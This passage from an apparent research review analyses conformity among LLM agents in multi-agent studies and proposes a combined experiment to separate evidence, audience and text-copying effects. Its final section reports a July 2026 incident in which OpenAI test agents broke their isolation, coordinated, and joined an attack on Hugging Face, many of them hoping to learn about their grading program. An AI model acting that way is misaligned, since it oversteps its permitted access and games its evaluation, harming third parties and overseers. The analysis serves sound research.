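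The next table covers agents that gave in to three peers. In the hidden condition, the researchers replaced the agent's first answer with a note that it had submitted one.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Bridge score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Bridge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
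| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

When their first answer was visible, agents on three of the four models clearly still represented the bridge to that answer while stating the peers' answer, though agents on Llama barely did. When the first answer was hidden, agents on all four models represented the bridge, so the models must have worked it out again from the question. The signal was mostly faint, and when the researchers counted only the top ten words, the score fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the others.

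Ni and Zou caution that representing a premise is not the same as believing it. A low bridge score also does not show that an agent changed its mind. When a coordinator ordered agents to give a wrong answer regardless of what they believed, nearly all obeyed, which is a clear case of public compliance. The bridge score was 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 for the other models.

A high score also doesn't rule out informational influence. Ruth, the committee member who votes for A because two colleagues' files outweigh her own, still knows that her file favoured B. Similarly, an agent that weighed its own answer against those of three peers and sided with them would have had to work out its own answer first.

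The researchers also pushed the activations of agents that had given in towards the original bridge. At the most effective strength, this restored the original answer in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for an unrelated bridge. For Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%. The push had no effect in the other two models. Ni and Zou suggest that the Qwen agents' behaviour looks like public compliance without private acceptance. But reminding Ruth of her file might also change her vote, so the result shows that the original answer could still be recovered but doesn't explain why the agents had dropped it.

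The rise from 8% to 89% in Qwen3.5-4B is the largest effect in the study, but it comes from an exploratory comparison and only one model. In Llama, the figure fell. A model that sees its first answer may become committed to it, or may just copy it. Neither explanation involves a change of audience, so researchers should check whether agents could see their own earlier answers before comparing conformity rates between studies.

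### Private views written into the prompt

In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026), 20 agents discussed a policy in each of 100 scenarios, such as a return-to-office rule. The prompt assigned 16 of them a private view against the policy and four a view in favour. Before the discussion, each agent gave its true opinion after being promised that nobody else would see it. Across eight models, the opposed agents then went along with the policy in public at rates of 64% to 94%.

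The prompt and the scoring push these rates up or make them hard to interpret. The prompt told opposed agents that others seemed to support the policy, and gave them the goal of sharing their thoughts while fitting in. A program scored each statement by keywords and counted neutral statements as conformity, so an agent that only asked a question about costs could count as a conformer. Human raters who checked the scoring for one model found more conformity than the program did (70% rather than 58%), but they could also choose only between conform and dissent.

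YS tested the first problem by removing the claim about others' support and the goal of fitting in. Conformity then ranged from 52% to 92% across models. It fell from 92% to 52% for Llama 3.3 70B, hardly changed for Kimi-K2.7 and rose from 79% to 89% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. YS concludes that conformity emerges from the interaction and that instruction-following does not explain it.

The ablation shows that many models conform without an explicit instruction to fit in, but not that they do so without being told about a social penalty for dissent. The shorter prompt still described who had endorsed the policy, and YS had designed those descriptions to imply such a penalty. In one, respected neighbours praise a ban on petrol leaf blowers in a way that makes opponents look anti-environment.

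YS also asked for agents' own views only before the discussion, so an agent that later supported the policy might have found the others' arguments convincing. The assigned view stayed in the agent's prompt, which makes persuasion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Agents did not conform more when authority was stronger, as they would have if they feared a penalty. Average conformity was 88% at the weakest of five levels of authority, where a few peers had casually mentioned the policy, and between 80% and 88% at the other four.

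Another test is to add a lone public dissenter, because people who are hiding their views should be readier to speak after someone else does. After two rounds, YS inserted a message in which an agent expressed serious concerns and asked whether anyone shared them. The message gave no specific argument against the policy, so the others mainly learned that one member dissented. Open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of scenarios for GPT-4o, but in at most 26% for each of the other seven models.

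YS then tried stronger messages on four models. When the dissenter claimed that several people privately agreed, the rate rose to 64% for GPT-4o and from 9% to 47% for Llama. When the dissenter claimed that an anonymous poll had found 80% opposed, the rates were only 25% and 36%. Kimi's rate never changed. If agents were silent because they thought they were alone, the poll should have raised the rates most. They may have doubted a poll that nobody had mentioned before, or their silence may have had another cause, such as a habit of polite agreement.

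### Revealing the private votes

In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) revealed private votes that agents had actually cast. Their benchmark, Phantom-Bench, contains 480 cases in which four agents must each choose to proceed, block or send the case for review. One case concerns a bank client's unusual $5 million transfer, for which the right choice is review.

Each agent first decided alone. It then saw comments that hinted at a wrong answer without stating a vote, and gave a "public decision" along with its estimate of what the others privately believed. In other conditions, agents saw neutral comments, read that a majority supported the wrong answer, or saw both the hinting comments and the other agents' private decisions. The table shows the accuracy of four of the nine models.

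| Model | Alone | Hinting comments, public decision | Neutral comments | Stated majority for the wrong answer | Private votes revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 66% | 75% | 66% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 58% | 81% | 63% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 60% | 57% | 35% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 29% | 73% | 26% | 77% |

All nine models did worse with the hinting comments than alone. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of deciding in public, because the prompt changed in several ways at once. The public prompt added the peers' comments, described the answer as a public decision and included a second question about the peers' beliefs. It also dropped the instructions to judge in isolation and not to seek consensus. It didn't specify who would see the decision.

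The comments also contained arguments. In the bank case, one pointed out that the client had supplied all the required paperwork, a reason to approve the transfer. An agent with no interest in social approval might find that persuasive. The neutral comments show that the mere presence of comments did little harm in most models, though Llama was an exception. To isolate the effect of a public setting, the researchers would have needed agents that read the hinting comments and then answered in private.

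When the private votes were revealed, most agents that had been right alone but wrong after the comments returned to the right answer. The share ranged from 62% to 100%, depending on the model. These agents might have misjudged what the others thought and felt free to dissent once they knew. But the votes are also evidence about the right answer, so Ruth would follow them even in a secret ballot.

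Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, may just follow whichever majority the prompt states. It recovered in 99.6% of cases when it saw the votes, but it also chose the wrong answer 61% of the time when the prompt included a single line stating that the majority had chosen it. A better test would disclose private votes on a matter of taste, where they show what the group would accept but not who is right.

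### Which findings conflict

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues found agents that agreed in public and dissented off the record, while Huang and colleagues found the reverse. The studies differ more in design than in substance. Ghaffarizadeh's debates penalized disagreement and had no correct answer. In Huang's chats, there was a correct answer, attackers kept arguing against it, and dissent carried no penalty. The choice rule given earlier predicts more compliance in the debates and more persuasion in the chats.

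One model, GPT-OSS-120B, took part in both. With three attackers, it ended on the false answer more often than any other model, yet its public and off-the-record positions in the costly debates differed in only 12% to 13% of turns. A model that readily adopts its peers' position in private as well as in public would produce both results, but a model that kept its original position in the debates would also show the small difference between public and off-the-record positions.

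YS's results do not contradict those of Huang and colleagues either. YS assigned the private views and never asked for them again, so the experiment could not have detected private acceptance. Revealing private opposition worked well in Phantom-Bench and poorly in YS's groups, but the two tests revealed it differently. The Phantom-Bench prompt presented the votes as true, and they concerned a question with a right answer, while YS's agents heard about a poll from one of their peers. The difference in results would be expected if disclosure works mainly as evidence.

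Huang and colleagues and Ni and Zou come closest to a real conflict. Both used factual questions and peers who insisted on a false answer, and neither penalized dissent. Ni and Zou conclude that agents can agree less than their statements suggest, whereas Huang and colleagues conclude that a false answer has spread further than the transcript shows. Both could be true of the same agent, which might name Rome in private while its activations still contained Spain. Ni and Zou could test this by giving a private probe to the agents that gave in. If those agents went back to Madrid, they had only complied. If they still answered Rome, the trace of Spain would be left over from working out one answer and accepting another.

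## A combined experiment for AI agents

To find out why AI agents copy one another, researchers would have to vary both the peers' evidence and the audience in one experiment. Bito and colleagues came closest by varying both, but they had models choose a fruit, which has no right answer, so nobody could work out how far the models should have followed their peers. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* used an urn task with right answers but did not vary the audience. A new experiment could use the urn task, vary the audience as Bito and colleagues did, and add controls from the experiments on people.

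### The procedure

Suppose the agents work for a maintenance team that has to find out which of two software updates, A or B, caused a fault. A program picks the faulty update at random before each case and generates the test results that agents see, so the experimenter knows exactly how accurate the results are. An agent earns 10 points for a correct answer. The experiment would run like this:

1. Each agent answers alone many times, at first with no test result and then with one. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou used repeated independent trials to measure how often a model chooses each answer by itself.
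2. In the main runs, the agent sees one private test result with a stated precision of 0.667, 0.8 or 0.95.
3. It also sees that three peers chose A. In half the runs, the prompt explains that each peer had its own test result with a precision of 0.667 and answered without seeing the others. In the other half, it explains that each peer picked at random.
4. The prompt states who will see the agent's answer. In the secret condition, no other agent will. In the named condition, the three peers will see the answer next to the agent's name and can take points away. In the evaluator condition, the peers see nothing, and a program that never learns which update was faulty awards points for apparent ability.
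5. The agent then gets a private probe. Half the agents still have the peers' answers in their prompt, and half don't.
6. In later runs, the answers of real agents replace the scripted ones, so that each agent sees what earlier agents chose.

The random guesses in step 3 copy the choices of Goeree and Yariv's uninformed predecessors. The laboratory would not have to lie about them, because three random picks agree a quarter of the time and it could use only those cases. It could select unanimous informed peers in the same way. The selection doesn't change how strong the evidence from their answers is, since informed peers who agree are still eight times as likely to agree on the faulty update as on the other one.

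The most useful runs give the agent a strong test result that contradicts its peers. A result for B with a precision of 0.95 gives odds of 19:1 on B, while three informed peers give odds of 8:1 on A. Combined, these give A a probability of 8/27, or 0.30. If the peers guessed at random, the probability is 0.05. An agent answering only for accuracy should therefore choose B in every condition, so the rate of A answers would start low and an audience could raise it substantially. If the agent's own result had a precision of only 0.667, A would have a probability of 0.80 with informed peers, and the agent should follow them. Models in the earlier urn task nearly always chose an option with that much support, so an audience could hardly have raised the rate.

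In step 5, an agent that returns to B with the peers' answers still in view was probably only complying. If those answers are removed, an agent that keeps no notes should answer as it did alone. If it doesn't, something else in the prompt has affected it. Some agents should get only the private question, in case giving a public answer first affects the private one.

### A worked example

The next table gives invented figures for how often agents choose A when their own test result, which has a precision of 0.95, favours B.

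| Condition | Chose A | Log-odds of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5% | −2.94 |
| Uninformed peers, secret answer | 10% | −2.20 |
| Informed peers, secret answer | 46% | −0.16 |
| Uninformed peers, named answer | 24% | −1.15 |
| Informed peers, named answer | 72% | 0.94 |

The informational effect is the difference between informed and uninformed peers when the answer is secret, or 46 − 10 = 36 percentage points. The audience effect is the difference between named and secret answers when the peers are uninformed, or 24 − 10 = 14 points. When the peers are informed, naming the answer adds 72 − 46 = 26 points. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of naming, or 26 − 14 = 12 points.

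Naming the answer raises the log-odds by 1.04 when the peers are uninformed and by 1.10 when they are informed, so the effect is almost the same size in both conditions. It changes more answers in the informed condition because more agents there are close to undecided. The log-odds therefore give little support to the conclusion that agents feel more pressure from informed peers. Subtracting rates in Asch-type experiments creates the same problem, so the laboratory should report the interaction on both the rate and log-odds scales.

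A logistic regression can estimate all the effects together:

log-odds of choosing A = a + b × own + c × peers + d × named + e × (named × peers) + f × evaluator + g × text

- "Own" is the log-odds on A from the agent's test result, here −2.94.
- "Peers" is the log-odds that the peers' answers justify. It is 2.08 for three informed peers, the logarithm of 8, and zero for random guesses.
- "Named" and "evaluator" are 1 when that audience will see the answer and 0 otherwise.
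- "Text" is 1 when the peers' answers appear in the prompt and 0 when the agent answers alone.

The value of a measures any general leaning towards A, which the laboratory can keep near zero by swapping the labels between runs. In the example, b is 1.00, c is 0.98, d is 1.04, e is 0.03 and g is 0.75. These imaginary agents give roughly the right weight to the peers' evidence, but they also respond to being named and to the mere presence of the peers' answers. The example has no evaluator, so it gives no value for f.

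A value of c well above b would mean that agents trust their peers more than the stated accuracy warrants. This would be a mistake about evidence, so it should not count as conformity pressure, which d and e would measure. The coefficient f would measure a reputational motive.

The interaction would need by far the most data. If every run used a different case and wording, about 110 runs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the 14-point audience effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the 12-point interaction would take about 390 runs per condition. Repeating one prompt hundreds of times would not replace varying the cases and wordings. The regression should also let each wording have its own audience effect, so that one unusual wording can't produce the whole result.

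### Copying text

Apart from the effects of evidence, approval from peers and reputation, a language model may be more likely to repeat a peer's answer simply because the words are already in its prompt. In the worked example, random guesses raised the rate of choosing A from 5% to 10% even when the answer was secret. Evidence can't explain this increase because the guesses were random, and an audience can't explain it because no one else saw the answer.

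Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested how much apparent conformity remains when there are no peers. They asked six open models a multiple-choice question, inserted some text and asked again. In the main conditions, the text was six lines asserting the same wrong answer, and only their supposed source changed. The table shows how often models abandoned a correct answer.

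| Text before the second answer | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| An option that did not exist | 15.2% |
| A wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The same answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Adding plain person labels lowered the rate, and even a panel of experts raised it only 13 points above the rate for bare assertions. An experimenter who compared only the expert panel with the request to double-check would have attributed a 69-point difference to social influence. Some of the 66.5% may also come from disruption by the inserted lines, since models still abandoned 25.7% of their right answers when the lines asserted the right answer with no speaker.

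However, the result for bare assertions doesn't measure copying alone, because a model may reasonably treat a claim like "The answer is B" as evidence, as Hu and Qu acknowledge. In a further test on two of the models, they attributed the same six lines to different sources. Lines attributed to a random string changed far fewer answers than lines attributed to a person, a database or a reference work, so the models seem to have responded partly to whether the text looked like evidence. All six models were also small, at 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and they couldn't reason before answering because the researchers read each answer from the probabilities of the option letters. Larger models that reason first may copy less.

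There is better evidence that models copy words regardless of what they mean. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that models give a higher probability to words that appeared earlier in the prompt, even when the researchers had chosen those words at random. The researchers named this *contextual entrainment*. For example, according to *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), an irrelevant mention of Tokyo can make a model more likely to answer "Tokyo" when the right answer is Beijing. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the effect of some added text on a word as

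log P(word, given the text and the question) − log P(word, given the question alone)

A model that writes "A" 5% of the time alone and 10% of the time after reading the text has a score of log 2, or 0.69. The coefficient g is slightly larger, at 0.75, because it compares odds instead of probabilities.

This score measures every effect the text has on the model, including persuasion. To isolate copying, the laboratory could swap the labels A and B in the peers' records and explain the swap in the prompt. Three peers who blame the update the agent knows as A would then write "B". An agent that follows their meaning would answer A, while one that copies their text would answer B.

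With matching labels, following and copying shift the log-odds in the same direction, so the total shift is the sum of their effects. With reversed labels, the shift towards the answer the peers meant is the following effect minus the copying effect. Suppose the shift is 2.8 with matching labels and 1.3 with reversed ones. The following effect is then (2.8 + 1.3)/2, or 2.05, and the copying effect is (2.8 − 1.3)/2, or 0.75.

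An agent that overlooks the reversal would appear to have copied, so the laboratory should ask the same model, in separate runs, which update the peers had blamed, and rewrite any prompt the model often misreads. Every condition should also have the same number of lines. Hu and Qu found that repeating one line could be more persuasive than adding speakers with different names, so a longer list of peers may persuade partly through repetition.

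If the laboratory has access to a model's internals, it could also try disabling the parts responsible for copying. Researchers have reduced contextual entrainment by disabling certain attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a prompt to another. This would be a useful second check, but it might also make the model worse at reading what its peers said.

### What an audience means to an agent

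A person in a voting booth can see that nobody is watching, but an AI agent has to rely on the prompt, and it may know that developers usually read everything it writes. The experimenter should therefore promise only that the agent's peers won't see its answer, which is all the secrecy the experiment needs. After some runs, the experimenter could ask the agent who will see its answer. This question should come last so that it doesn't draw attention to the audience beforehand.

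The agent might believe the promise more readily if it had seen the arrangement work. Over several practice cases, peers could comment on named answers and deduct points for some, but never react to secret ones. The experiment should also include runs that don't mention an audience, a control that the vote on fruit lacked.

The penalty is harder to make real. A person who annoys her colleagues has to work with them the next day, but an agent's run usually ends after its answer, and nothing carries over to the next run. Threatening to take away its points may therefore just describe a situation in which people tend to conform. Varying the number of points would help test this. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points and disagreeing loses 5. By the choice rule given earlier, an agent that cares only about points should answer A if the probability of A is above 0.25. An agent with the strong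 test result for B should then give in to informed peers, since A has a probability of 0.30, but not to uninformed ones, since it has a probability of only 0.05. With a 10-point penalty, the threshold falls to zero and the agent should give in to both. If agents conform just as much with a penalty of one point as with ten, they are probably responding to the description of a social situation rather than to the points.

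Reward during training could give the penalty lasting consequences. Developers train many agents with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely in future. A laboratory could train one set of copies on cases in which peers take reward from named dissenters. A comparison set would lose the same amount of reward at random, whatever it answered. The laboratory would then test both sets on new cases. If the first set conformed more than the comparison set, but only when named, the penalty would have produced something that works like conformity pressure. This result would matter because agents that work in groups may receive similar rewards by accident, but it would not show why existing models conform.

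Models may also recognise the experiment, as the audit in *The PIMMUR Principles* found, and newer models may do so more often. Older models correctly identified the experiment in 51% of cases in a pilot review, compared with 65% for newer ones in the main audit. The pilot covered different studies, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The maintenance story partly disguises the experiment, but a stated precision of 0.667 still makes it look like a probability exercise. The agent could instead learn how accurate a test is from a list of past cases and their outcomes. This is closer to how people learn whom to trust, but the experimenter would know less exactly what accuracy the agent had inferred. The experimenter could also write many versions of the prompt, have a fresh copy of the model guess what each one is testing, and compare results between the versions it recognised and those it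 did not. If an audience effect appeared only in the recognised versions, the agent would probably be imitating the textbook finding.

### Peers that share their errors

Three matching answers are much weaker evidence if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Copies of one model are likely to do so, because they have the same training and may misread evidence in the same way. *The PIMMUR Principles* gives this as a reason why groups built from a single model can reach a consensus that reflects the model's biases rather than influence among its members.

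Suppose three advisers each have a precision of 0.667 and all choose A. If their errors are independent, each answer doubles the odds on A, so the odds become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. If their errors are identical, the second and third answers add no information once the first is known, so the odds are only 2 to 1, a probability of 0.667.

Even a small overlap between the advisers' judgements removes much of the benefit. Suppose the advisers share a single judgement in a tenth of cases and judge independently in the rest. The probability that they all choose A is 0.33 if A is right and 0.067 if it is wrong. When they all choose A, the odds that A is right are therefore 5:1, a probability of 0.83. If they share a judgement in half of cases, this probability falls to 0.72.

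Suppose an agent has evidence for B, three advisers favor A, and each of the four signals has a precision of 0.667. If the advisers are independent, the agent should follow them, because A has a probability of 0.80. If the advisers make identical errors, they provide only one adviser's worth of evidence, which exactly balances the agent's own. An agent that copies less after learning that its peers run on the same model may therefore be reasoning well, so the reduction doesn't show that it is under less pressure from copies of itself.

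The proposed experiment limits this problem by generating a separate test result for each informed peer and stating how the peer used it. The problem returns when real agents replace the scripted ones, because copies of the same model may, for example, all misunderstand the stated precision and agree without influencing each other. The laboratory should run some groups with a single model and others with several, and give each agent's case to another copy that sees no peers. If the isolated copy also answers A, peer influence isn't needed to explain the agreement.

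### Growing a real cascade

In step 6, agents answer one after another, and each sees all the earlier answers. *The PIMMUR Principles* objects to herding studies that only paste invented peer answers into a prompt. This design meets that objection because the agents' own choices shape what later agents see. Every agent gets one test result with a precision of 0.667. In both the secret and named conditions, later agents see the earlier answers labelled with random numbers. In the named condition, a panel of peers also sees who gave each answer and can impose the penalty.

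AI agents make it easy to check whether a run of matching answers is a cascade. The experimenter can save the prompt at any point and run it again with the opposite test result. An agent that chooses A both times is ignoring its own evidence. Çelen and Kariv had to ask people to commit to a cutoff in advance to learn the same thing.

The experimenter can then rerun the same prompt with one other change at a time:

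- Describe the earlier answers as random guesses. If the agent returns to its own test result, it was treating those answers as evidence.
- Hide the agent's answer from the panel. If it returns to its own test result, it was responding to the panel.
- Reverse the labels. If the agent now repeats the peers' word, even though the word means the other update, it was copying text.

An agent with several reasons to agree may react to more than one change if it needs all of those reasons, or to none if any one of them is enough. Some reruns should therefore combine the changes.

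Comparing whole sequences is complicated because answers given under threat of a penalty are poorer evidence, so later agents in the named condition have good reason to trust them less. To keep the evidence the same, the laboratory could take the earlier answers from a secret sequence and show them, truthfully described, to new agents whose own answers will be named. It could also show answers from a named sequence, again truthfully described, to new agents whose own answers will be secret.

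### Three ways to break a cascade

Once a sequence has settled on A, the experimenter can copy it and continue each copy differently. One copy should continue unchanged and another should get a neutral message of the same length, because some cascades break without intervention, as many did in the experiments by Goeree and colleagues. YS used a threshold of more than a 30-percentage-point rise in open opposition, which would work here if the experimenter first subtracted the rise in the unchanged copy.

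The table describes three interventions and what their results would suggest.

| Intervention | If later agents switch to B | If they stay with A |
|---|---|---|
| A new public test result favours B | They had been following the evidence | They respond to the audience, copy text or overestimate the evidence for A |
| The panel no longer sees answers | They had been seeking approval or avoiding the penalty | They think A is right, or copy text |
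| The agents' private votes, mostly for B, become public | They treat the votes as evidence, or no longer expect a penalty | They doubt the votes, still expect a penalty or copy text |

The new test result should be strong enough to break an informational cascade but no stronger. If only the first two of 20 answers for A revealed a test result, the public odds on A are 4:1. A new result with a precision of 0.8 gives odds of 4:1 on B, which exactly cancels the public odds on A, so the next agent should follow its own test result.

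An agent that counted all 20 answers as separate tests would put the odds on A at about a million to one, so the new result would barely change its estimate. It would be following the evidence but overcounting it. To check for this, the experimenter could run another copy of the sequence that states how many independent tests the answers reflect. If agents then switch, they had overestimated the evidence.

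Pressured agents might also switch after a new public result, because it gives them an acceptable reason to dissent or leads them to expect that others will. The experimenter could test this by giving the result to only one agent and telling it that nobody else has seen it. An agent following evidence should still switch, while one worried about the panel would have no new publicly known reason to dissent.

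When removing the audience, the experimenter should announce the change without explaining it. If she said that agents had been afraid to dissent, she would also be telling later agents that the earlier answers were unreliable. To test for a reputational cascade, she would remove only the evaluator.

Disclosing private votes is the hardest of these interventions to interpret because, as with Phantom-Bench, the votes may work as evidence or as reassurance. Experimenters can separate these effects in the laboratory by disclosing the same votes to agents that answer in secret and agents that answer by name. An agent that answers in secret has no penalty to fear, so any switch shows that it treated the votes as evidence or copied them. If disclosure moves named agents further, measured in log-odds, the extra movement suggests that the votes also reduced their fear of a penalty. If the private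 votes favour A as well, there is no hidden dissent, which counts against a preference-falsification cascade.

### The July 2026 incident

A recent case of agents joining one another in wrongdoing lacks nearly all of these comparisons. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises, some of them impossible. The agents were meant to be isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 hoped to learn about the program that would score their exercises, 25 mentioned an assignment from another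 agent or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or return a favour. The investigators lacked time to check these classifications closely, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it. The reasons fit informational influence fairly well, since another agent's progress was a sign that the attack might succeed. But one agent recognised that the attack was outside its task and continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part, which could reflect any of the motives. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal model, so many may have joined because they reasoned alike. To tell these explanations apart, the investigators would have needed agents that knew of the same opportunity but not that others had taken it, and agents that saw others join but could hide their own choice. They would also have needed to ask agents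 privately whether they thought joining was worthwhile, but they had no access to the internal model.
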